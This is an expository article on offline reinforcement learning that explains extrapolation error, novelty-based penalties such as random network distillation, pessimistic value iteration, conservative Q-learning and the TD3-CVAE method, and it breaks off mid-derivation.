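# Novelty Prediction Error as a Penalty in Offline Reinforcement Learning

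## Offline learning and the overvaluing of unseen actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent, a program that makes a sequence of decisions, learns from rewards which actions work best. Usually the agent learns online, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it can't act while it learns and has only a fixed set of recorded experience. This suits fields where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) mentions robotics, healthcare, education and driving. The main difficulty is that the agent must estimate the value of actions that don't appear in the data, and standard algorithms tend to overestimate it. One family of remedies scores how unfamiliar each action is and lowers its estimated value to match. These scores come from research on the opposite problem of getting online agents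 to seek out the unfamiliar.

At each step the agent observes a state s (such as a robot's joint angles and speeds), takes an action a (such as the torques on its joints), receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a new state s′. These four items form a transition, and an offline dataset is a list of transitions, often about a million. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset is called the behavior policy, and the learner usually does not know it. The agent tries to maximize its return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. At the common setting γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

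The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. It obeys a recursion. On average over the possible next states,

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where a′ is the action the policy picks in s′. Actor-critic algorithms train two neural networks around this equation. The critic estimates Q, and the actor chooses actions to maximize the critic's estimate. To train the critic, the algorithm takes a transition from the data, computes the right-hand side using the critic's own current estimate, and moves Q(s,a) towards the result. That right-hand side is the bootstrapped target. When there are only a few possible actions the algorithm needs no actor and simply takes the largest Q(s′,a′).

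### From one wrong guess to a wrong critic

Everything in the target comes from the dataset except a′, which the actor supplies. As Levine and colleagues point out, the critic therefore evaluates only recorded states during training, though the actions can be new. An action is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the data rarely or never contains it in similar states. The critic is a neural network, so it still returns a value for such an action, but little or no training data has shaped that value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

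Suppose a delivery robot's log covers two states. In the corridor, the robot always drove forward, for no reward, and reached the top of some stairs. There it always turned back, for a reward of 1, and the episode ended. Driving on would have wrecked it, for a reward of −10, but it never did so. The critic correctly learns that turning back is worth 1. It has no data for driving on from the top of the stairs, and happens to estimate the value of that action at 5. With γ = 0.9, the target for driving forward in the corridor is therefore 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 5) = 4.5, when it should be 0.9. A state one step earlier would get 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, and the error would keep spreading to earlier states. Training fits the critic to these wrong targets just as it would to correct ones. Because the log never shows the wreck, training does not correct the 5, and the final policy sends the robot down the stairs.

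Accidental errors like the 5 are to be expected when there are many unseen actions, because some guesses will be too high and others too low, and taking the maximum selects the high ones. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that extrapolation error is not necessarily biased upwards, but maximization turns it into lasting overestimation.

The error can also compound. Suppose that in some state the recorded action is waiting, which earns nothing and leaves the robot where it was. No other action there earns anything either, so the true value is 0. The critic currently values waiting at 1 and, because a network's outputs for similar inputs move together, always rates some unseen action 20 percent higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next target for waiting is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Fitting that target raises the value of the unseen action too, so the value of waiting grows by 8 percent a round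 and reaches about 2,200 after 100 rounds.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the general mechanism into an inequality. Write ζₖ(s,a) for the critic's total error after round k, and δₖ(s,a) for the fresh error it makes in fitting that round's target. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

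Each round adds a new error to the discounted worst error at the next state. Even if no new error exceeded δ, the total could reach δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. Even this bound is not guaranteed for OOD actions, because training never directly reduces their new errors.

The effect is large in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned side by side from the same transitions, but only one of them chose the actions that filled the dataset. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while its partner's stayed stable. Training on a million transitions from an expert did not help, because the offline agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took. Kumar and colleagues saw the same problem with soft actor-critic (SAC) on expert data from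 HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Returns were negative while the critic's estimates were huge, and more data did not fix this, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting.

If the behavior policy picks actions uniformly at random, no action is OOD, and according to Levine and colleagues an unmodified actor-critic can then do very well. This is consistent with this diagnosis, but Fujimoto and colleagues also blame datasets with too few samples of a stochastic transition, and training that concentrates on state-action pairs the learned policy seldom visits. A novelty score mostly addresses the unseen actions.

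If the robot were learning online, it would correct its mistake after one bad trip. The critic overrates driving on, the actor tries it, the robot logs a transition with reward −10, and the critic's estimate falls. Overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the agent to try new actions. An offline agent can't collect new transitions, so its overestimates are not corrected this way.

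Levine and colleagues sort the remedies into two groups. Some methods hold the actor close to the behavior policy. This is safe but can limit performance. If the behavior policy is random, the learned policy has to stay nearly random too, even if the data would support a much better one. Other methods estimate how uncertain the critic is about an action and discount the action's value accordingly. The relevant uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. Novelty scores are one way to estimate it with little computation.

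### Scores for novelty

An online agent often explores too little, especially in tasks that give a reward only after hundreds of correct moves. A common fix is to add a novelty bonus b(s,a) to the reward. The bonus is low for familiar state-action pairs and high for unfamiliar ones.

The oldest kind of bonus is based on visit counts. If the agent has tried a state-action pair n times, the bonus is proportional to 1/√n, so after four visits it is half what it was after one, and after a hundred it is a tenth. The bonus shrinks at this rate because the confidence interval around an average does too. Strehl and Littman's 2008 algorithm adds this term and comes with a guarantee on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that counting fails in large problems because the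 agent almost never sees the same state twice, so nearly every count is zero. The paper replaces counts with pseudo-counts, which come from a model that assigns each state a probability ρ. After the model is trained on the state once more, it assigns a new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), so a large increase in probability means the state was rare. In the video game *Freeway*, pseudo-counts began near zero for a new event and grew in step with the true counts, though at a fraction of their size.

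Random network distillation (RND), from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, does without any model of probabilities. It uses two networks. The random network, f, starts with random weights and never changes, so it turns each input x into a meaningless but fixed list of numbers. The predictor, f̂, trains on the agent's experience to reproduce that list. The bonus is the squared error that remains:

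$$b(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

Training lowers the predictor's error in matching the random network on the training inputs and on similar inputs, because the same weights map similar inputs to similar outputs. Far from the training data, training does not constrain the predictor to match the random network, so the error usually stays large. Papers also call the random network the "target" or the "prior", but it is unrelated to the critic's bootstrapped target. Offline methods feed both networks the state and the action together so that the error reflects whether an action is unusual for its state.

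Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the share of the other digit while keeping the total number of images constant. The error on fresh images of that digit fell steadily as its share rose. In this test, ordinary gradient training did not teach the predictor to copy the random network everywhere. A good enough predictor might do so, and its error would then be low for every input. The test used images, however, and an offline agent for a walking robot needs the error to behave the same way on short vectors of joint angles and torques.

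Burda and colleagues train the predictor to match a fixed random network, rather than to predict something about the world such as the next state, because this removes some sources of error unrelated to novelty. A novelty score should measure only the error that comes from lack of data. Some error comes from chance instead. For example, an agent can't learn to predict static on a television from any amount of data, so if it is rewarded for failed predictions, it may stay to watch. Error also remains when the predictor is too simple for its task, or when training fails to find the best fit. A fixed random network involves no chance, and the designer can give the predictor enough capacity to match it, but training can still fail.

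*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trains several networks to predict the next state from the same experience and uses the variance of their predictions, or ensemble disagreement, as the bonus. The networks agree where data is plentiful because they have fitted the same answers, and disagree elsewhere because each extrapolates from its own random starting weights. Randomness in the environment distorts this bonus less than it distorts prediction error, because with enough data the networks settle on the same average outcome. Burda and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, RND's error estimates the variance of an ensemble whose members all learn to output zero, without the need to train many networks.

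Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed to keep the score and flip its sign. An online agent adds b(s,a) to visit the unfamiliar, and an offline agent subtracts it to stay away. With a penalty coefficient α that sets how conservative the agent is, the bootstrapped target becomes

$$r + \gamma\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha\, b(s',a')\right].$$

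The penalty applies to the next action a′ for reasons specific to their algorithm. The next case, a proof about pessimistic value iteration, shows when subtracting uncertainty is sound. For the delivery robot, suppose turning back has a novelty score of 0, driving on has a score of 3, and α = 2. The value of driving on drops from 5 to −1, the maximum returns to 1, and the corridor gets its correct target of 0.9. Errors in the novelty score matter more when it is used as a penalty than when it is used as an exploration bonus. If the score misses a strange state online, the agent only has a little less incentive to explore it. Offline, the actor searches for actions with a high estimated value and a low penalty, so it will find strange actions that the score misses.

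### The benchmark and what its averages hide

Most of the methods in this field report results on D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks with datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues introduced in *D4RL* (2020). Its best-known part covers locomotion with three simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and offers the same kinds of dataset for each:

| Dataset | Contents | Transitions at release |
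|---|---|---|
| random | actions of an untrained policy | 1 million |
| medium | actions of an SAC agent whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything the "medium" agent experienced on its way to that level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | expert and weaker data in equal parts | 2 million |

There is also a purely expert dataset. What a novelty score must do depends on the kind of dataset. A medium dataset covers a narrow range of behavior, so most actions are unfamiliar. A medium-replay dataset contains widely varied behavior, much of it poor.

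AntMaze is harder. A four-legged robot with eight joints has to reach a goal in a maze, and it earns a reward of 1 only when it arrives. In most of the datasets the robot was recorded walking to other places, so the learner has to join parts of different recordings into a route. When Fu and colleagues ran existing methods on the medium and large mazes, nearly all scored zero. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains the critic to give low values to actions outside the data, scored 61 and 54 on the two medium datasets and about 15 on the large ones, while no other method scored above 8.

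These figures are normalized scores:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}.$$

*Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives HalfCheetah reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert, so a return of 5,000 corresponds to a score of 42.5. The expert in the locomotion tasks is an SAC agent, and a good offline method can score above 100. In AntMaze, the score is close to the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

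Papers usually average these scores over tasks, which can hide very different results. In the original D4RL tests, plain imitation of the data scored 111.9 on Hopper medium-expert and 6.4 on Walker2d medium-expert, so the mean of 59 is far from both scores. Each task score is also an average over a few training runs with different random seeds. Fu and colleagues used three seeds, as did Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) when they compared predictor designs in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. If runs typically differ by 10 points, a three-run mean is uncertain by about 6, which is more than many of the gaps between rival methods. Practice has improved somewhat, and the main results in *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026) average ten seeds, with 10 test episodes per locomotion evaluation and 100 for AntMaze.

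Tuning is probably the bigger problem. Fu and colleagues asked researchers to choose settings on some tasks and report results on others. Many papers instead pick settings for each dataset by testing the trained policy in the simulator, which is online interaction that an offline method is supposed to do without. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) lists separate settings for each locomotion dataset, with one coefficient ranging from 0.1 to 3 and the actor's learning rate varying tenfold. A penalty coefficient lends itself to this kind of tuning because the raw error of a random-network predictor has no natural scale.

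In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that scores from different papers are often not comparable because they reflect tuning effort as well as the algorithm. They reran ten methods under a fixed budget, giving each method one range of settings for all datasets and training 20 policies with settings from that range. They then drew eight policies at random, let a selection procedure try them one episode at a time, and tracked the true average return of whichever policy looked best so far. No method did well on all nine datasets, and more testing did not always help. On Hopper's medium data, some policies had a worse average return but a better best episode than their rivals, and for a while each extra test made the procedure more likely to choose one of them.

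## Pessimistic value iteration

Subtracting a novelty score from a value estimate is easiest to justify when the score is an upper bound on the estimate's error. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, introduced pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), an algorithm that relies on this condition, and proved a guarantee for it. PEVI computes a bound on the error of each value estimate, subtracts it, and chooses the actions with the highest remaining values. It is pessimistic because it judges each action by the lowest value that is plausible given the data.

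### Two arms

The simplest case is a bandit, a problem with one state and one decision. Each action, or arm, gives a random reward, here between 0 and 1, and the learner has to pick an arm based on past records. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 samples and arm B has averaged 0.9 over 3. A greedy learner picks the arm with the highest average, which is B.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n samples lies within a distance w of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where

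$$w = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Setting δ = 0.025 for each arm gives 95 percent confidence that both intervals hold at once. The width is then about 0.05 for A and 0.85 for B, so the lower bounds on their true means are about 0.55 and 0.05. A pessimistic learner picks A because its lower bound is higher.

Picking the highest of several averages favors overestimates, as with the critic's guesses about unseen actions. Suppose B is replaced with ten arms that pay 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, each sampled three times. Each arm has a 22 percent chance of paying out at least twice, which would put its average at 0.67 or more, ahead of A's. The chance that at least one arm does this is 91 percent, and the greedy learner then gives up half of A's reward. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the same luck that inflates an estimate also makes the learner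 choose it. Choosing by lower bound prevents this here. Requiring all eleven intervals to hold at once reduces A's lower bound only to 0.54, while no arm with three samples can have a lower bound above 0.

If every interval contains its arm's true mean, the arm the pessimistic learner picks is worth at least its own lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound, which is at most 2w below the best arm's true mean. So the learner's loss is at most twice the width w of the best arm's interval, however wide the others are.

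### The algorithm and its bound

PEVI extends this argument to problems with many steps. Each episode has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. The data are K recorded episodes. Jin and colleagues assume only that the data come from the same environment the agent will face, so the behavior policy can be anything and can even change from one episode to the next.

Let V̂ be the algorithm's current estimate of how much each state is worth from step h + 1 onwards. The Bellman update of a state-action pair, written 𝔹V̂(s,a), is the expected reward plus the expected V̂ of the next state, or in other words the average bootstrapped target. The learner does not know the environment's probabilities, so it has to work with an estimate from the data, 𝔹̂V̂(s,a). An uncertainty quantifier is a function Γ that bounds the error of this estimate everywhere at once with high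 probability:

$$\Pr\Big(\big|\hat{\mathbb{B}}\hat V(s,a) - \mathbb{B}\hat V(s,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s, a, h\Big) \ge 1 - \xi.$$

Here ξ is a small chance of failure that the designer sets. The algorithm starts at the last step, with V̂ = 0 for whatever comes after it, and works backwards:

1. Estimate the Bellman update of every state-action pair from the data.
2. Subtract Γ from it.
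3. Clip the result to between 0 and the number of steps left, since no return can lie outside that range.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result. That result becomes the state's value V̂ for the step before.

The anti-exploration target from the previous section, r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − αb(s′,a′)], makes the same subtraction, but only when the next action's value enters a target, so the critic stores the unpenalized estimate. The two methods agree as long as the actor also accounts for the penalty when choosing actions.

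With probability at least 1 − ξ, the loss of the learned policy π̂ against the optimal policy π* satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big].$$

The right-hand side is twice the uncertainty summed along the path that the optimal policy takes.

To see why, write ι for the true Bellman update minus PEVI's penalized estimate. The raw estimate is off by at most Γ in either direction, and PEVI then lowers it by Γ, so ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. Jin and colleagues show that the loss of a greedy policy is at most

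$$\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] - \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h].$$

The first sum measures how much the algorithm undervalues the optimal policy's actions. The second increases the loss when ι is negative, meaning that the algorithm overvalues the actions it chose itself, as normally happens without a penalty. The penalty keeps ι from going negative, so the second sum can only reduce the loss, and the first is at most twice the summed Γ. The optimal policy depends on the environment and not on the data, so chance in the data cannot make it favor overvalued actions.

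### Why one path is enough

For a problem with few states and actions, Γ is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N counts how often the data contain the state-action pair at that step. This is the count-based exploration bonus with its sign changed. If the environment is deterministic, the optimal policy follows a single path, and only the counts on that path enter the bound. Quadrupling those counts roughly halves the bound. The delivery robot's best path is to drive forward in the corridor and turn back at the stairs, and its log has many examples of both. The log has no examples of driving over the edge, but this doesn't loosen the bound because the optimal policy never does that.

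For the same reason, PEVI can outperform the policy that produced its data. The log may consist mostly of bad routes, as long as it covers the good route often enough.

An unpenalized method needs much broader data coverage than a pessimistic one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) measures coverage with a coefficient C, which compares how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the data. Without a penalty, the error bound grows with the square root of the largest C among all candidate policies. If an agent has two choices at each of 20 steps and every choice leads to a new state, there are over a million paths, and the largest C is at least a million for any dataset. With pessimism, the bound depends instead on the C of a single policy.

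Even if the data miss the best policy, Jiang and Xie's guarantee still holds relative to any other policy that the data cover well. In the two-armed bandit, the pessimistic learner does at most about 0.09 worse than A, whatever B is. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a similar condition, a cap C on the ratio of a policy's state distribution to that of the data. In one-step problems with S states and N samples, the expected loss from never having seen the right action is then at most 4SC/(9N). With 100 states, C = 2 and 10,000 samples, that is under 0.01. Some coverage is still necessary. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coefficient is infinite.

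Counts are useless when states rarely repeat, so Jin and colleagues also treat linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of d features, φ(s,a). There they prove that the following is an uncertainty quantifier:

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top.$$

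The matrix Λ accumulates the features of the recorded pairs, so Γ is small for a pair whose features resemble many recorded ones. The factor β grows with d and H and sets the scale. If the data cover the optimal path, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. In Bayesian terms, the square root is the standard deviation of the predicted value after seeing the data. Apart from β, the formula contains no rewards or values. In a linear problem, lack of data causes errors only when features are unfamiliar, so this is the clearest case in which the agent should subtract exactly a novelty score.

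The uncertainty along the optimal path is also unavoidable, up to the factor β. Jin and colleagues prove this by constructing two environments that are so hard to distinguish from the data that no algorithm can do well in both. The action taken at the first step leads either to a state with reward 1 at every later step or to one with reward 0. Action 1 is more likely to reach the rewarding state in one environment, and action 2 is more likely to reach it in the other. Suppose the probabilities are 55 and 50 percent, and the data contain each action 100 times. The observed frequencies then differ by 0.05 on average with a standard error of 0.07, so the worse action often looks better in the data. With ten later steps, choosing it lowers the expected return by 0.5.

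Pessimism can also be applied without working backwards through a known number of steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes LCB-Q, a version of Q-learning that processes recorded transitions one at a time and subtracts a penalty in each update. It is the offline counterpart of an online algorithm that explores using upper confidence bounds, and it resembles actor-critic training more than PEVI does.

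### When pessimism loses

Suppose B's true mean is 0.9. The pessimistic learner still picks A and loses 0.3 on every future decision. The guarantee holds but is uninformative, because it limits the loss to twice B's width, which is 1.7, and no loss can exceed 1. B would need 19 samples with the same average for its lower bound to exceed A's. A greedy learner and an optimistic one, which compares upper bounds, would both have chosen B with three samples.

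Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied how general this problem is. They fixed the number of samples per arm and asked how badly each rule could do over all possible reward distributions. The rules that pick the arm with the highest lower bound, the highest average or the highest upper bound all came within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst case, because the worst case depends on the least-sampled arm and no rule can remove the uncertainty about that arm. They also proved that no algorithm is close to the best on every problem, because any rule that does very well on one problem does arbitrarily worse, relative to the best achievable, on another.

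Which rule does best depends on which arms the log samples heavily. If these include some good arms, the pessimistic rule finds one of them, but if they are all bad, it picks a bad arm and the optimistic rule does better. In simulations with two arms, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best on half of the problems. When Xiao and colleagues added arms and chose at random which ones the log sampled heavily, the pessimistic rule soon did best on nearly all of the problems, because a random selection of many arms almost always includes a good one.

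PEVI is optimal relative to the uncertainty along the optimal path. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues divides the loss by that uncertainty, so a large loss can still count as optimal when the best actions are scarce in the data. Xiao and colleagues prove a similar result for bandits. Relative to the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value, the pessimistic rule's loss stays within a factor of √(log n), where n is the total number of samples, while the losses of the greedy and optimistic rules can be larger by any factor. Whether this measure is appropriate depends on the application. It seems reasonable for a log of competent driving, since the good actions are mostly in the log. If the log contains poor decisions, pessimism can preserve the habits that the learner was supposed to improve on.

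### A penalty without a score

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which stood out on AntMaze in the original D4RL tests, is pessimistic without computing any uncertainty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's training that pushes down the values of the actions the policy would choose and pushes up the values of the recorded ones. In its basic form the critic minimizes

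$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big],$$

where π is the current policy, π_β the behavior policy, and α sets the strength. If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

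Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) point out in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* that CQL behaves like PEVI with an implied uncertainty of π/π_β − 1. They add that its actual behavior may differ with neural networks.

In the bandit, the behavior policy chose B 3 times out of 1,003. CQL's implied uncertainty is about 333 for B under a policy that always picks B, and 0.003 for A under a policy that always picks A. This ranks the actions as Hoeffding's bound does, but it measures something different. If the dataset were 1,000 times larger with the same proportions, B would have 3,000 samples and its Hoeffding width would fall from 0.85 to 0.03. CQL's ratio would stay at 333, because it depends on how rare B is relative to A and not on the number of samples of B. The coefficient α has to correct for this, and Kumar and colleagues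 do find that the α their theory requires shrinks as data accumulate. The penalty can also be too small. If a state appears only once in the data, a policy that copies the action taken there gets no penalty, even though its estimated value rests on a single sample.

The implied penalty also changes during training because it depends on the current policy. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the penalty's average over the policy's own actions equals the Pearson chi-square divergence, a standard measure of distance between two distributions. This average is 0 when the policy matches the behavior policy. For single actions the penalty can be negative. If a policy picks A and B equally often, the penalty raises A's value by 0.5α and lowers B's by 166α. Kumar and colleagues therefore guarantee a lower bound on the policy's average value in each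 state, not on every Q(s,a). They regard this as an advantage, since a bound on every action would underestimate values more than necessary.

The two kinds of penalty differ most when α is large. CQL then tends towards the behavior policy's most common action, while an explicit penalty tends towards the policy that minimizes the total score. The latter is dangerous if the score is mistakenly low for a harmful action. Raising α makes that action more attractive relative to the others, and lowering α makes the agent rely on its raw estimates again. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that no setting of α corrects for such an error.

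They tested this with a score close to RND, the disagreement of an ensemble whose members learn to predict random functions. On Cartpole, a simple balancing task, explicit pessimism beat methods that use no uncertainty estimate, including CQL. It collapsed on Catch, a small game with image-like observations, and never reached the score of plain imitation on Atari video games with 1 percent of the standard data. Their own method, which uses the same score to limit how far the policy may stray from the behavior policy, did two to four times better than imitation on Atari and about as well as CQL. The comparison probably understates what explicit penalties can do, because they subtracted the score only from the targets of recorded pairs. Training therefore never penalized unseen actions directly, whereas PEVI lowers the value of every pair. Their test of their own method on the game *Seaquest*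 is harder to discount. A score trained on the state and action together did clearly worse than one that used only the estimated probability of the action under the behavior policy.

### The demand on a learned score

PEVI's guarantee carries over to a learned score b(s,a) only if a single α makes the penalty αb(s,a) at least as large as the error of the estimated Bellman update for every state-action pair. A constant penalty of H satisfies this condition, but it makes every clipped value 0 and the choice of action arbitrary. For the bound to be useful, the score must also be small along the path of some good policy.

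The error of an RND predictor has no such guarantee. It measures the distance to a random network's output, in units unrelated to reward. If all rewards doubled, the critic's errors would roughly double and the RND error would stay the same. Tuning α can correct the overall scale, but not a score that is too low for some unseen actions and too high for others. In a linear problem, fixed features connect novelty to value error. A deep critic learns its own features as it trains, so a separate predictor may not have high error on the same inputs as the critic.

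The spread of an ensemble of critics at least has the units of value, and in linear problems suitably randomized ensembles recover PEVI's penalty. With neural networks, the members can share a mistake. If five critics all extrapolate a value of about 5 for driving down the stairs, where the true value is −10, their spread is near 0 but their error is about 15. On three tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that the minimum over an ensemble tended to overestimate actual returns, even with more members, while CQL's predictions stayed below them.

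The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a useful penalty can violate it. In the delivery robot example, a score of 3 and α = 2 lowered the value of driving on from 5 to −1. That is still 9 above the true value, and a valid bound would have needed α to be at least 5. The robot still turned back, because turning back had a value of 1. The agent acts well if the penalized values rank the actions correctly. This is a weaker requirement, but a robot with continuous torques has infinitely many actions to rank.

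Pessimism can also apply to whole critics, which avoids scoring each action. Jiang and Xie describe a method that keeps all candidate Q-functions consistent with the recorded transitions and assigns each policy the lowest value that any of these functions gives it. Its guarantee needs no Γ, but the method requires a search over functions for every policy under consideration. *UNIQ* (2026) instead tries to correct the score by adjusting the degree of pessimism in each state, using ensemble disagreement calibrated to match observed errors. Any such calibration has to use recorded actions, where errors can be checked, but the penalty matters most for unrecorded actions.

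## TD3-CVAE: subtracting an exploration bonus

Pessimistic value iteration computes an estimate for every state-action pair, including those missing from the data, so it can lower every estimate. A neural critic trains only on recorded transitions, so the designer has to put the penalty where it will affect unseen actions. Rezaeifar and colleagues, who proposed subtracting the exploration bonus instead of adding it, worked out where to put the penalty and built an agent called TD3-CVAE. It combines TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network whose error serves as the bonus. RND, the obvious choice for the bonus, performed poorly in their experiments.

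### Where the penalty goes

The simplest option is to subtract b(s,a) from each recorded reward, which gives the critic the target

$$r - b(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Subtracting the bonus from the reward has almost no effect. The pair (s,a) comes from the dataset used to train the bonus network, so b(s,a) is close to 0. Unseen actions enter the target through a′, and nothing lowers their value. A penalty on the reward can work if the agent also trains on steps simulated by a learned model, as in MOPO and MOReL, because a simulated step can start with an unfamiliar action.

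Rezaeifar and colleagues instead subtract the bonus of the next action:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big].$$

The bonus takes only a state and an action as input, so the agent can compute it for an untried action without knowing what reward or next state would follow.

Suppose a recorded transition has reward 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the next state offers two actions. The critic values a familiar action at 10 and an unseen action at 50, and their bonuses are 0.1 and 60. Subtracting the bonus from the reward changes almost nothing, because the recorded pair's bonus is about 0. The maximum then picks the unseen action, and the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. Subtracting each next action's bonus from its value instead gives 9.9 and −10, so the maximum picks the familiar action and the target is 1 + 0.99 × 9.9 = 10.8.

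With continuous actions, the algorithm can't compare every action, so the actor supplies a′. The actor therefore needs the penalty too, and in TD3-CVAE it maximizes Q(s,a) − b(s,a). If it maximized Q alone, it would pick the unseen action, and the target would be 1 + 0.99 × (50 − 60) = −8.9, which is far too low for a state with a familiar action worth 10. The final policy would also take the unseen action whenever it reached this state.

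### Equivalent in theory but not in training

The two placements are equivalent if the algorithm can update every state-action pair exactly. To see this, write the version with the penalty on the reward as

$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_a Q_k(s,a), \qquad Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r - b(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q_k(s',\pi_{k+1}(s'))\big],$$

and the version with the penalty on the next action as

$$\pi'_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_a \big[Q'_k(s,a) - b(s,a)\big], \qquad Q'_{k+1}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q'_k(s',\pi'_{k+1}(s')) - b(s',\pi'_{k+1}(s'))\big].$$

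Suppose that Q′ₖ = Qₖ + b at some round k. Then Q′ₖ − b is just Qₖ, so both versions choose the same policy. Substituting Qₖ into the last formula gives

$$Q'_{k+1}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q_k(s',\pi_{k+1}(s'))\big] = Q_{k+1}(s,a) + b(s,a).$$

The relation therefore also holds in round k + 1. If the starting values satisfy Q′₀ = Q₀ + b, it holds in every round, and the two versions produce the same sequence of policies.

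With other starting values the sequences can differ, but Rezaeifar and colleagues point out that both versions still converge to the policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of r − b. That policy therefore still includes an unfamiliar step if the step raises the rest of the return by more than its bonus.

The proof assumes that every state-action pair is updated, including unseen ones. In the example, penalizing the reward would lower the unseen action's value to 50 − 60 = −10, but only through an update that starts from that action. No recorded transition starts there, so offline training never makes this update and the value stays at 50. Subtracting the bonus from the next action's value works because the penalty applies whenever the algorithm uses that value, and the algorithm often uses the values of unseen actions.

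The position of the bonus in the target matters little in practice. The 2021 preprint subtracts it outside the discount, which makes the penalty about 1 percent stronger at γ = 0.99. The 2022 conference version subtracts it inside the discount, as the proof requires. In that version, Rezaeifar and colleagues describe their method as a practical generalization of pessimistic value iteration that accepts any exploration bonus but has no theoretical guarantee.

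### The penalty as a pull towards the data

Levine and colleagues distinguished methods that keep the actor close to the behavior policy from methods that lower uncertain value estimates. Rezaeifar and colleagues show that subtracting a bonus is a limiting case of keeping the actor close to a reference policy built from the bonus.

Let α be the penalty coefficient and τ a positive number called the temperature. The reference policy gives high probability to actions with a low bonus:

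$$\pi_b(a|s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha b(s,a)/\tau}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a} e^{-\alpha b(s,a)/\tau}.$$

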